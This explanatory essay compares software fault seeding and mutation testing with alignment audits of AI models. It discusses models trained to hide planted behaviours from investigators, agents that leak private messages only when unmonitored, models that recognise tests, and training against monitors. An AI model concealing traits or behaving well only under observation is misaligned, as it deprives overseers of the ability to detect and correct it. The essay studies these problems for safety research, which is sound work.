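# Why planted software faults differ from misalignment shaped by training

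## Planted faults, misaligned models and the comparison between them

Fault seeding measures how good a test is. Someone plants known faults in a system, and a tester who does not know where they are looks for them. The share of planted faults the tester finds is used to estimate the share the tester finds in general. Software engineers have used the method since the 1970s. AI safety researchers now use a similar one, in which they train a model to have a known unwanted trait, give it to an investigator without revealing the trait, and count how often the investigator identifies it. The trait stands in for misalignment, which means goals or behaviour in an AI system that its developers did not want. How far the results apply to misalignment that nobody planted depends on how closely the two resemble each other, and on whether anyone can check.

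### Where seeding came from

Gerald Weinberg, a programmer who wrote about the psychology of his trade, proposed deliberately adding errors to programs in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, which IEEE Computer Society's *Gerald M. Weinberg* (1995) dates to 1971. He called this "bebugging". He worried mainly that programmers trusted their own code too much. If a system secretly inserted random errors into a program and recorded where they were, programmers would have a reason to keep looking, because they would know it contained errors that somebody else had put there.

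The precedent for planting faults in software was SAGE, an American air-defence system. Its operators watched radar screens for eight hours at a time for targets that almost never appeared, conditions in which attention lapses. Psychologists had found that people catch a larger share of signals when signals are more frequent, so SAGE added false targets to the screen. It also tracked these targets, which let it score each operator's performance. Weinberg wanted both benefits for programming, but he conceded that nobody could imitate a real bug as well as SAGE could imitate an aircraft.

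Harlan Mills of IBM used seeding for a different purpose in 1972, to estimate how many faults a program still contained. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, compares his method to the way biologists count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, then catch a second batch and estimate the population from the share of that batch that is marked. Mills skipped the first catch and added known faults to the program instead.

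Say that a team plants 20 faults in a program and its testers find 16 of them, or 80%. Along the way the testers also find 40 real faults. If they find real faults at the same rate as planted ones, those 40 are 80% of the total, so the program had about 50 real faults and 10 are left. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, gives the general formula:

N = S × n / s

Here S is the number of planted faults, s is the number of planted faults the testers found, n is the number of real faults they found, and N is the estimated total number of real faults.

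With counts this small, the estimate is unstable. If the testers had found 15 planted faults instead of 16, the estimated number of remaining faults would rise from 10 to 13, and if they had found 17, it would fall to 7. Larger samples reduce this instability, but they don't test the assumption that planted and real faults are equally easy to find. If real faults are only half as likely to be found, the 40 that the testers found are 40% of the total, so the program started with 100 and 60 remain, compared with the formula's estimate of 10.

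Realistic faults are hard to plant because, as Pfleeger points out, you do not know what the typical faults are until you have found them. Records from similar past projects help if such projects exist. Faults also vary in difficulty. If some resist every debugger, the search reaches only the easier ones, and the estimate then covers only those, according to the Air Force report. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarizes an experiment with 408 seeded versions of 17 programs, in which planted and real errors were roughly comparable in difficulty but varied widely within each kind.

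Testers can also estimate the number of faults in a program without planting any, by having two groups test it independently. In Pfleeger's example, one group finds 25 faults and the other 30, with 15 in common. The first group found half of the second group's faults, so it presumably found half of all the faults, which puts the total at 50. This method doesn't require anyone to know what a real fault looks like. But if both groups miss the same hard faults, the estimate is again too low, and even close agreement between the groups won't reveal the error.

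### Mutants, including the ones nobody can catch

Mutation testing automates the planting of faults. A tool makes many altered copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change made by a fixed rule, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than". Testers run their tests on the original and on each mutant. If the results differ, the tests have detected, or "killed", that mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that a set of tests detects.

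Course notes titled *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
if (a < b)
    return a;
return b;
```

One test passes in 1 and 2 and expects 1. Changing `<` to `>` makes the function return 2, so the test fails and the mutant is killed. Deleting the first two lines makes the function always return b, which is 2 here, so the test catches that mutant too. A test with 2 and 1 would miss the deletion, because b is then the right answer. Surviving mutants like this are useful because they point to a missing test.

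Changing `<` to `<=` matters only when a and b are equal. The program then returns a instead of b, which is the same number, so no input produces a different output. A change that alters a program's text but not its behavior is called an equivalent mutant.

Equivalent mutants make the score misleading. The test with 1 and 2 kills two of the three mutants above, or 67%, but no test could kill the third. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, therefore counts only non-equivalent mutants. No general procedure can decide, for every program, which mutants those are, so a tester may not know whether a surviving mutant is equivalent or shows a gap in the tests.

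There are two usual reasons to care whether tests catch a swapped symbol, even though real bugs are often much messier. First, competent programmers write programs that are close to correct, so many real faults are small slips. Second, tests that detect simple planted faults also tend to detect complicated real ones, a relation known as coupling. Both claims are empirical, and software researchers have been able to test coupling against records of real bugs.

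### Model organisms and alignment audits

In biology, a model organism is typically a species, such as the laboratory mouse, that researchers study to learn about others; *on model organisms 1* covers the term's history. AI safety researchers borrowed the term for an AI model that they deliberately give a known unwanted trait so that they can study it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, argues that a model that was very good at deception would evade the available detection methods, so nobody would know it was deceptive. It therefore recommends starting with models that are known to be deceptive because somebody designed them that way, and finding out which methods catch the deception.

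*Three types of model organism* distinguishes models that researchers build to have a particular trait from "natural" ones, where they alter an ordinary training process and watch what develops. For example, they might reward a model for reasoning that looks good to a monitor. Researchers choose the conditions for a natural model organism, but training determines what form the result takes. The comparison with fault seeding fits the purpose-built models much better.

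An alignment audit investigates a model, before or after release, for unwanted goals or behaviour. The closest thing to fault seeding in this field is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 language models for testing such audits. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questions the model, sometimes with extra tools, and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeds if another AI model judges that any of the guesses is correct. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generates many varied openings for the target model to continue.

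| | Fault seeding | Alignment auditing |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody plants | A known fault | A known unwanted trait |
| What carries it | A seeded program or mutant | A model organism |
| What looks for it | A tester or a set of tests | An audit |
| What comes out | Share of planted faults found, or mutation score | Detection rate |

*AuditBench* is closer to mutation testing than to Mills's estimate, since each of its models carries one behaviour, as each mutant carries one change. It measures the investigator's ability, which is roughly what Weinberg wanted. It can't estimate how much misalignment remains in a model, because no one plants 20 traits in a model about to go on sale and counts how many are found alongside the real ones.

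At first, many of the models confessed to their planted behaviours when asked, which Sheshadri and colleagues considered unrealistic. They collected the exchanges that had drawn out confessions, rewrote the answers to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. The models then confessed much less often but kept the planted behaviours, and those given the more effective version of this training were harder to audit. The researchers produced this concealment deliberately to make good test cases, but the worry about real misalignment is that ordinary training could produce it without anyone intending to.

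### How training can shape what a test finds

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers that determine what text it produces. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times over. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's numbers to make whatever led to high scores more likely and whatever led to low scores less likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this process as selection among patterns inside the network, in which a pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes scores well.

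The training algorithm adjusts the model using only the score. Suppose a coding model's reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a rating from another model. If some of the test cases are wrong, a pattern that passes those too will score higher than one that just writes correct code, and to that extent training pushes the model away from what the developers wanted. Training doesn't necessarily produce the highest-scoring pattern, because it stops well short of perfection and can't reinforce a trick the model never tries. Developers also do some of the selecting themselves when they examine the trained model, dislike something they see, and change the training.

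A passive fault is a fault whose form does not depend on the tests used to look for it. If a programmer types `>` instead of `<`, for example, running tests will not change the symbol, however many are run. Optimization-shaped misalignment is unwanted goals or behaviour whose form was influenced by training that rewarded looking good on some measure, so what the measure missed helps explain the form the fault took.

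In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) describe the mechanism as a loop in which developers deploy a model, detect some failures, use those in the next round of training, and repeat. Training therefore removes only the failures that developers detected. Their example is an email agent that must never disclose the private messages it handles. One version never discloses them. Another complies while reviewers are checking its traffic but leaks a little when they have stopped and a negotiation is stuck.

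In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) work out how an honest agent and a leaky one fare in training. When the scoring would register a leak, neither agent leaks, so they earn the same reward. Unscored episodes provide no training signal about either agent. Their rewards can differ only in scored episodes where the scoring would miss a leak. If leaking is the only way to close the deal in such an episode, the leaky agent earns the reward for closing it and the honest agent does not. Training therefore favours the leaky agent, and does so more strongly the more it rewards completing the task.

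None of this requires the model to know it is being tested. Suppose the reviewers read only English. Training then removes leaks from English emails, but leaks in Portuguese still close deals and earn reward, so the agent ends up leaking in Portuguese. It needs no concept of a reviewer or plan to deceive one, because the language of an email correlates with whether anyone checks it. The problem is worse if the model can recognise a test, because that gives it another, very general cue.

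Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, makes the same point with prey animals. Camouflage spreads because predators eat the conspicuous individuals, so this kind of concealment is "selected for, not consciously chosen". Ferrara contrasts it with the Volkswagen emissions case, where somebody at the company installed software that recognised a laboratory test and changed how the engine ran. In a trained model, the same structure could arise without anyone installing it, though Ferrara offers this as a working hypothesis and leaves the detailed mechanism to later research.

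The argument shows which way training pushes a model when the scoring misses some violations and some of those violations increase the reward. It does not establish how large the effect is, or that any particular model has turned out this way. Baum and colleagues accept that when the two email agents earn the same reward, the data do not determine which one training produces. A preference for simple solutions would favour the agent that always complies, since it has no exceptions to keep track of. A tendency to reuse abilities the model already has would favour the other, because language models are already good at reading context. Experiments are needed to determine which of these matters more.

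One difference between misalignment and planted software faults is how they respond to testing. Running a test on a software fault leaves it unchanged, but feeding test results back into training can change which misaligned traits are left to find, and may first remove those that are easiest to detect. A detection rate measured on planted traits may then no longer hold.

The other is the lack of ground truth, meaning cases whose correct label is known independently of the test. Software researchers can extract from a real project's history a bug that somebody reported and fixed, together with the faulty version, the corrected version and a test that tells them apart. Collecting such bugs is laborious, but it lets researchers check whether tests that catch mutants also catch real bugs. For misalignment there is no agreed collection of real cases to check against, and the most worrying cases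 would be those that every audit so far had missed.

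## The arithmetic of what survives a test

If each round of testing finds fewer faults than the last, the faults may be getting better hidden, or earlier rounds may have removed the ones that were easy to find. Passive faults can produce a steep fall in the detection rate without any fault changing.

### How passive faults can seem to hide

Say that a program contains 200 passive faults, 100 easy and 100 hard. In each round of testing, an easy fault has a 0.5 chance of turning up and a hard one has a 0.05 chance, and programmers fix whatever turns up. The average chance of detection therefore starts at 0.275. These are the expected numbers after each round:

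| Rounds completed | Easy faults left | Hard faults left | Hard share of survivors | Average chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.275 |
| 1 | 50 | 95 | 66% | 0.205 |
| 2 | 25 | 90 | 78% | 0.148 |
| 3 | 13 | 86 | 87% | 0.107 |
| 4 | 6 | 81 | 93% | 0.082 |
| 5 | 3 | 77 | 96% | 0.067 |

Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the faults were learning to evade the tests. But a hard fault has the same 0.05 chance of turning up in the sixth round as in the first. Only the mixture has changed. (This assumes that each round is a fresh attempt. If a team reruns identical tests on a program that behaves identically every time, the later rounds find nothing new.)

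A team that ignores the changing mixture can underestimate how many faults remain. The first round finds 55 of the 200 faults, and if the team expects each later round to find the same share of what is left, it will predict 40 survivors after five rounds. There are about 80. Mills's estimate of remaining faults is also too low if the team plants its known faults late. If it plants 20 after the fifth round, half of them easy, the next round finds on average 5.5 of those and 5.4 of the 80 real ones, so the formula gives about 20 real faults. Planting them before the first round would correct this on average, because they would go through the same rounds as the real ones.

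A model organism that goes straight from its makers to an auditor is like a fault planted late, because it has skipped the earlier rounds of testing that a real problem would have had to survive.

Testers have to follow individual faults to tell whether they are adapting or merely surviving. With a trained model, testers have to keep a copy from before the training and give both versions the same audit. If both versions have the unwanted trait but the audit finds it only in the earlier one, training has changed how the trait shows.

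### Rejecting failures and training them away

Filtering uses a test only to accept or reject a finished model, while training against a test changes the model until it passes. Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that the two have very different results even when the test is the same. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 review of the debate, summarizes his argument. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.)

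In MacDermott's example, developers have a list of training ideas, and one idea in ten produces an aligned model. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developers discard every model that fails and try another idea, the model that finally passes has a 9 in 18 chance of being aligned, or 50%.

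Now suppose the developers penalize failing the test during training. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to get around, meaning that a small change to the numbers inside a failing misaligned model makes it pass while leaving it misaligned. If training makes that change every time, the 81 misaligned models that would have failed now pass. Still only 10 of the 100 models are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 10%.

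He compares this to a donor who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and tests people by asking them to translate one sentence. If the donor asks strangers without warning, the money will probably go to someone who speaks French. But if the donor advertises the question beforehand, everyone has a reason to look up the answer, and the money goes to whoever happens to see the advertisement.

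The 50% follows from the setup by arithmetic, but the 10% also depends on a guess about where training leads. MacDermott concedes that nobody can be sure how the added penalty would change training's path.

The 50% figure assumes that ideas succeed or fail independently. In practice, much the same community comes up with all of them and tries them on similar models, so they may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first attempt fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if the third is the first to pass, it is about 1%. Developers who keep trying will always get a pass eventually, and averaged over all cases, the model that passes is aligned 10% of the time, no better than with training against the test.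 Developers therefore need to treat the number of failures as evidence too.

Real tests may also be much weaker than this one, and aligned models much rarer. MacDermott accepts that filtering would then achieve little. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. If the tests' errors are independent, passing seven tests of this quality would raise the chance from 1% to 56%. He was arguing against the claim that developers who detect misalignment can only pause AI development or train against the detector.

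Filtering can even make matters worse if misaligned models are more likely to pass. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) analyzes drawing several candidates at random and keeping the one with the highest score. It proves that if the chance of misalignment never falls as the score rises, selection cannot reduce misalignment, and drawing more candidates can only increase it or leave it unchanged. The reverse holds if the chance never rises with the score. The paper's candidates are answers from a single model, but the same mathematics applies to choosing between models.

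The relation between score and misalignment can also change direction partway up the scale. Suppose half of all candidates get a low score, and 60% of these are misaligned. Another 45% get a middling score, and 20% of these are misaligned. The remaining 5% get a top score, mostly by cheating, and 80% of these are misaligned. A random candidate is then misaligned 43% of the time. The best of three is misaligned 34% of the time, but the best of 50 is misaligned 75% of the time. A candidate picked at random from those with at least a middling score is misaligned 26% of the time, so here a pass mark is much safer than picking the highest scorer out of 50.

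### When a test is worth training on

One response to MacDermott is that training on a test can change how many models are aligned in the first place. Bayes' rule separates this from the quality of the test:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

In MacDermott's example the odds before the test are 1 to 9, and the ratio of pass rates is 90% to 10%, or 9. The odds after a pass are therefore 1 to 1. Training against the test might reduce the ratio to 1, which would make the test useless. But if the same training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers would still be better off than with filtering.

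That could happen if the pressure comes early. A weak model whose goals are still forming may learn to behave well because training keeps rewarding good behaviour, whereas a capable model with settled goals may learn only how to pass the test. A test that a capable model could easily game might therefore still help shape a younger one. This is a conjecture about how models develop, and we can't confirm or refute it with Bayes' rule.

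Filtering also requires more training. Only 18 of MacDermott's 100 models pass, so the developers need between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that passes. If they can do only three runs, there is a 55% chance that no model passes. If they then release one of the failures anyway, it has about a 1% chance of being aligned.

### The repair share

The outcome therefore depends on what training does to the models that a test catches. The repair share, r, is the fraction of these models that training makes aligned, rather than merely able to pass the test. In MacDermott's example, r is zero. The other values used here are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

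The test catches 81 of the 90 misaligned models. If training repairs a fraction r of those and leaves the aligned models aligned, the number of aligned models out of 100 is:

10 + 81r

All 100 models now pass. About 30 of them are aligned if r is 0.25, and about 71 if r is 0.75. Training beats one round of filtering when 10 + 81r is greater than 50, so r must exceed about 0.49. Even if r is 1, only 91 are aligned, because training corrects only models that fail the test, and 9 misaligned models passed from the start.

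The better the test, the more training has to repair before it is worth using the test that way. This table keeps the rest of the example and varies only the share of misaligned models that the test catches:

| Misaligned models caught | Chance that a passing model is aligned, with filtering | Training does better if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 0.15 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.49 |
| 99% | 91% | 0.91 |

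A test that misses half of the misaligned models is hardly worth saving as a filter for use after training. If a test catches nearly all of them, it is better saved than trained against, unless the training would repair more than nine in ten.

These thresholds apply only to models that pass, so they don't account for cases where no model passes. If a company with one training run filters, it releases an aligned model 9% of the time, a misaligned one 9% of the time, and nothing the other 82%. If it trains against the test, it always releases a model, which is misaligned (90 − 81r)% of the time, never less than 9%. So a company that cares only about avoiding a misaligned release should filter whatever r is. The case for training is stronger at a company that will release something regardless.

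Planting faults measures the detection rate, which is 90% in this example. It doesn't measure r, because r depends on what happens to a model after the test has caught it. The success rates in *AuditBench*, for instance, would be the same whether further training repaired all of the models the investigator caught or none of them. Fault seeding had less need for r, because a programmer who finds the wrong symbol can replace it with the right one. To estimate r for a language model, researchers have to train it against one test and then look for the trait by some other means, as several experiments have now done.

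Developers can also use different tests for different purposes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training on some indicators of good behaviour and holding others back for evaluation. Suppose r is 0.25 and the developers have two tests, both as good as MacDermott's, with independent errors. If they train on one and filter with the other, a passing model has an 80% chance of being aligned, and about 34 models in 100 pass. Filtering with both tests raises the chance to 90%, but only 9 models in 100 pass. The 80% figure depends on the errors being independent. If learning to fool the training test also teaches a model to fool the other one, the figure drops to 30%.

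The review gives an example from Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks. Developers can build a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour, and train the model against it. If they leave the probe unchanged during training, they can probably fit a new one to the finished model for evaluation. If they keep refitting the probe, it may work better as a training signal, but the finished model may no longer have internal signs that any probe can easily read.

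### Repeated testing and retraining

Developers who test a model, change its training and test again are doing something between filtering and training against the test. The training never uses the test score directly, but the score influences what the developers do next.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how testing can select for the motives that developers intended. A model that pursues reward above everything else does well in training, but developers can catch it with a test that credibly offers a high reward for harmful behaviour. Testing can also select for undetected motives, because a model whose goals depend on being released has a reason to look good whenever developers inspect it. Developers who repeatedly see the same failure may start to train on tasks that closely resemble their tests. The model then learns to behave well in tests, or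 to recognize them, which seems to have happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

MacDermott's numbers can show how far this moves the result. Say that when a model fails, the developers sometimes drop it and try a new idea, and sometimes patch it, meaning that they train it until it passes. Let p be the share of failures that they patch, and assume the worst about patching, that it never repairs a misaligned model. The chance that the model they end up with is aligned is:

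(0.09 + 0.01p) / (0.18 + 0.82p)

The denominator is the chance that any given idea ends in a passing model, either directly or after a patch, and the numerator is the chance that it ends in one that is also aligned. The chance that a passing model is aligned is therefore 50% with no patching and 10% with patching every time. It falls fastest when patching is rare. Patching one failure in ten already lowers it to 35%, and patching half of them lowers it to 16%. Most ideas fail, so patching even a small share of the failures can let many misaligned models through.

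A higher repair share offsets this. If r is about 0.49, the chance is 50% however often the developers patch, and above that patching helps. But a passing score looks the same whether a patch repaired the model or only taught it to pass, so developers who rely on one test can patch and retest many times without finding out which they are doing.

How developers respond to a failure probably affects r as well. They can penalize the behaviour that a test flagged, which is the simplest method and perhaps the most likely to teach concealment. They can fix the task that made cheating possible, or discard the attempts in which the model cheated so that training doesn't reinforce them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having another model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, drawing a principle from the description, and training on that principle. It is plausible that the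 principle would also cover versions of the misbehaviour that no test caught, but the review has no measured repair share to support this.

Some evidence suggests that the loop can do more than teach a model to pass the test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in August 2026 that AI agents which repeatedly adjusted their training methods to improve safety benchmark scores also reduced the same failures on a benchmark they had not used and in multi-turn audits. This makes a repair share of zero unlikely for those failures. Public benchmarks already measured all of them, so the result is less informative about failures that nobody has learned to measure.

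### A simulation of selection over generations

Developers also build new models from the data, designs and trained weights of earlier models that did well. Selection can therefore accumulate over generations even if no single model changes in response to a test. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explores this with a population of simulated models.

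Each model in the simulation is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has two numbers, a value (its actual effect on the world) and an alignment signal (how good it looks on a test). Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its value is negative and its signal is positive. The term refers only to this combination of numbers, since nothing in the simulation intends to deceive anyone.

Each question on a test activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score F is an average of the signals of the activated beliefs. The program then picks parents for the next generation, with a model's chance of being picked proportional to e^(βF), where β controls how strongly selection favours high scores. Value affects selection only through its correlation, ρ, with the signal.

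A simulation like this can show consequences of its assumptions that are hard to work out by hand. Because Eicher chose the correlations and starting mixtures rather than measuring them in real language models, it can't show how common harmful beliefs are in those models. Eicher also assumes that the beliefs are independent of one another and that their effects on the score add up, and acknowledges that this is a simplification.

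In the simplest version, value and signal follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, and the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The expected share of deceptive beliefs is 25% when ρ is 0, meaning that how good a belief looks is unrelated to how good it is. The share falls to about 17% when ρ is 0.5 and to zero when ρ is 1. With ρ at 0, selection raised the share from the expected 25% to an average of 35% over 50 runs, because it favoured beliefs that looked good and half of those were harmful. With ρ at 1, no deceptive beliefs remained. Final test scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 across this range, so they were almost no help in identifying the harmful populations. Stronger selection mainly brought each population to its final state sooner.

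Children in this version are exact copies of their parents. As with the passive faults in the program, the mixture of beliefs changes but no individual belief does. Unlike the faults, successful beliefs also multiply.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters, which he called benign, neutral and deceptive. The benign and deceptive clusters had the same average signal, so the test could not separate them and selection worked mostly against the neutral one. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final deceptive share was 32%. Eicher calls this troubling, but the 10% is the size of the deceptive cluster, while the 32% includes any belief with negative value and a positive signal, and some of those come from the other clusters. Part of the apparent rise therefore existed before selection began.

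In a further version, children could swap some of their inherited beliefs for random ones from the general pool. These mutations are random with respect to the test, but selection keeps the ones that score well. At the strongest setting of β, the average score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. With mutation, average value fell from −0.058 to −0.083 as β rose from 1 to 15. Random variation and a fixed test were enough to push scores close to 1 in a population whose average effect on the world was slightly harmful.

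In the last experiments, the testing also improved. When the correlation between signal and value rose over time, the deceptive share ended 4.4 percentage points lower than in the baseline, though test scores fell too. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average value when done alone. Combining both measures with mutation gave the best results, cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising value while scores stayed level. Eicher attributes this to the three working together, but he did not test them in pairs, so two of them might have done just as well.

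## Software studies that compare planted faults with real ones

The arithmetic so far has taken detection rates as given. Software researchers check whether a rate measured on planted faults also holds for real ones. They take programs with recorded real faults, run the same tests on both kinds of fault and compare the results.

### One program with 38 real faults

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, made this comparison on Space, a program of 5,905 lines from the European Space Agency. People had found and corrected 38 faults in it during testing and use. To make mutants, the researchers changed constants, swapped operators, negated conditions and deleted statements. They then drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests from a pool of 13,585 and worked out what share of the mutants and of the real faults each set detected. The averages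 were 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. (They left out mutants that no test in the pool killed, on the assumption that these were equivalent. If some were merely hard to detect, the 75% is a little too high.)

Andrews and colleagues also tested seven much smaller programs, known as the Siemens suite. These had no real faults on record, but ten people had planted faults in them by hand and tried to make them realistic. Depending on the program, the test sets detected an average of 90% to 99% of the mutants, but only 63% to 93% of the hand-planted faults. Andrews and colleagues concluded that hand-planted faults are harder to detect than real ones, so a testing method looks worse on them than it is.

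How the Siemens faults were chosen explains at least part of this. Their makers discarded every fault that 350 or more tests detected, about 38% of the total, and a further 18% that were too hard to detect. The remaining set therefore lacked the easiest faults, much like a program after several rounds of testing. Andrews and colleagues mention this as support for their conclusion. It does support the claim that these particular faults are hard to detect, but it doesn't show whether people who plant faults by hand would produce harder ones than programmers make by accident.

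Space was also the only program in the study with real faults. When Namin and Kakarla repeated the comparison on Space with a different mutation tool, they found only a weak correlation between a test set's mutation score and the share of real faults it detected. Both results can be true, because test sets can detect 75% of mutants and 77% of real faults on average even if the sets that detect the most mutants are not the ones that detect the most real faults. Someone who uses Mills's formula to estimate how many faults remain needs the averages to match, while someone choosing between two test sets needs mutation scores to correlate with real fault detection.

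### How Defects4J is built

René Just and colleagues assembled a much larger collection of real faults for a 2014 paper, *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* They searched the version histories of five open-source Java programs, totaling 321,000 lines, for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, and found 1,179 candidates. They could compile 836 of them, and in 437 of those at least one test failed before the fix because of the bug and passed after it. Programmers often commit a bug fix together with unrelated changes, so the researchers read every fix and removed the unrelated changes, discarding the cases where they couldn't. This left 357 faults.

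The collection became Defects4J. For each fault, it contains the faulty and fixed versions of the program and the tests that reveal the fault. It has since more than doubled in size, and researchers also use it to evaluate automatic program repair.

Defects4J can serve as ground truth because the label "faulty" does not come from the tests that researchers want to evaluate. Typically, the existing tests passed, somebody noticed the program misbehaving, and a developer wrote a new test to reproduce the problem. The clearest example is a failure that a user reports after release, since the original tests did not catch it. If researchers labelled a program faulty whenever its original tests failed, those tests would have a perfect detection rate by definition. Not every entry in Defects4J has this background, and the version histories don't always show whether a bug had reached users.

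The label still depends on somebody noticing the fault and on a test that reproduces it. Just and colleagues point out that bug trackers don't list every fault, and that a developer's experience affects whether anyone can link a report to its fix. Faults that nobody has noticed are missing from the record. Suppose a program has 100 faults, 80 of them are on record, and a set of tests detects 60 of those. The detection rate is 75% for the recorded faults, but could be anywhere from 60% to 80% for all 100. A rate near the lower end is more likely if tests tend to miss the same faults that people miss. Nobody can work out this range for a real program, because nobody knows how many faults are missing.

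### Which real faults are coupled to mutants

Just and colleagues ran the developers' tests with and without the one that exposed a real fault. They counted the fault as coupled if including that test killed any additional mutants. They used 230,000 mutants and found that 73% of the 357 faults were coupled.

Some of this coupling arises because the new test runs more of the program. Added tests that reached statements no earlier test had reached killed 28 more mutants on average. Tests that reached no new statements killed only 2 more on average, and about 40% of them killed no additional mutants.

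The check also runs in only one direction, showing that a test which exposes the real fault kills some new mutant. The case for mutation testing depends on the reverse, that a test written to kill the mutant would expose the real fault. Several tests might kill the same mutant, and perhaps only some of them would expose the real fault.

In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) used a similar check at Google. Most of their data, almost 15 million mutants from six years of work, concern how programmers react when a code-review tool shows them mutants that their tests failed to kill. The more often programmers working on a file had seen mutants, the more tests they wrote, and the less likely new mutants in that file were to survive. Testing did not grow in this way for files where programmers saw only coverage reports, which list the lines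 that tests run. These data are good evidence that mutants change how programmers test, but they don't involve real faults.

Petrović and colleagues collected 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's programmers had fixed in the previous six months, in C++, Java, Python and Go. They counted a bug as coupled if a mutant in the lines affected by the fix survived the earlier tests but not the tests that came with the fix. By this definition, 1,043 bugs were coupled, or about 70%. The 2014 study found a similar figure using different programs, all in Java, while two-thirds of the Google bugs were in other languages. This is some evidence that neither figure is a fluke, but it is less evidence of how other mutation rules would do, because the two studies used largely the same ones. Some of the Google bugs had also not caused trouble in the field. Petrović and colleagues infer that their tool would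 have shown programmers a relevant mutant when they introduced a coupled bug, but whether the programmers would then have written a test that caught the bug is a further guess.

Both teams also looked at why some faults had no coupled mutant. Just and colleagues examined all 95 of theirs, and the Google team examined a random 50 out of 459:

| Reason | Just and colleagues | Petrović and colleagues |
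|---|---|---|
| An existing mutation rule is too weak | 25 (26%) | 14 (28%) |
| A new rule could produce a coupled mutant | 7 (7%) | 13 (26%) |
| No suitable rule exists | 63 (66%) | 23 (46%) |

Faults in the first two rows are fairly easy to handle by adding rules to the tool. For example, a rule could swap two arguments in a call, which programmers sometimes do by mistake. But more rules produce more mutants, and programmers at Google already see only a selection of them.

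The last row is a bigger problem for anyone who plants faults. In the 2014 study, 37 of those 63 faults came from an incorrect algorithm, which the developers had to modify or rewrite. Another 7 came from code that should not have been there. Some of the faults were small but depended on unusual circumstances. One program used the condition `u * v == 0` to check whether either of two numbers was zero. Computer arithmetic has a limited range, so the product can come out as zero when neither number is. The fix was to check each number separately.

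If the sample of 50 is typical, no obvious mutation rule would cover about 14% of the Google bugs, compared with 18% in the 2014 study. Mutation rules make small changes to an existing program, so they are poor at representing faults in which a programmer correctly implemented the wrong idea.

### The dispute over test suite size

A test suite is a set of tests for a program. Just and colleagues also asked whether suites with higher mutation scores detect more real faults. They generated 35,141 suites automatically and found 194 faults that some of their suites detected and others missed. For 182 of these, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites ran. The correlation between mutation score and detection was usually moderate or strong.

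In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Mike Papadakis and colleagues argued that suite size was responsible for the correlation. A larger suite has more chances to detect any fault, planted or real. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of detecting a given real fault and, independently, a 1% chance of killing any given mutant. A suite of 10 tests then detects the fault about 10% of the time and kills about 10% of the mutants. For a suite of 100 tests, both figures are about 63%. Mutation score therefore correlates with detection if researchers mix the two sizes, but not among suites of the same size.

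In the 2014 study, test suites from one tool had 68 tests on average and suites from another had 6,929. Counting only mutants in code that both suites ran doesn't correct for this difference, because a larger suite can still run the same code on many more inputs.

Papadakis and colleagues used real faults from Defects4J and from CoreBench, a collection of faults in C programs. When they compared test suites of equal size, the correlations between mutation score and real fault detection were all weak. But the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size.

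A weak correlation between suites' scores and fault detection can still reflect a useful difference, because a suite either detects a particular fault or doesn't, and much of that is luck. Suppose the higher-scoring half of suites detect a fault 30% of the time and the lower-scoring half 20%. The correlation is only about 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, but a high-scoring suite is 1.5 times as likely to detect the fault as a low-scoring one.

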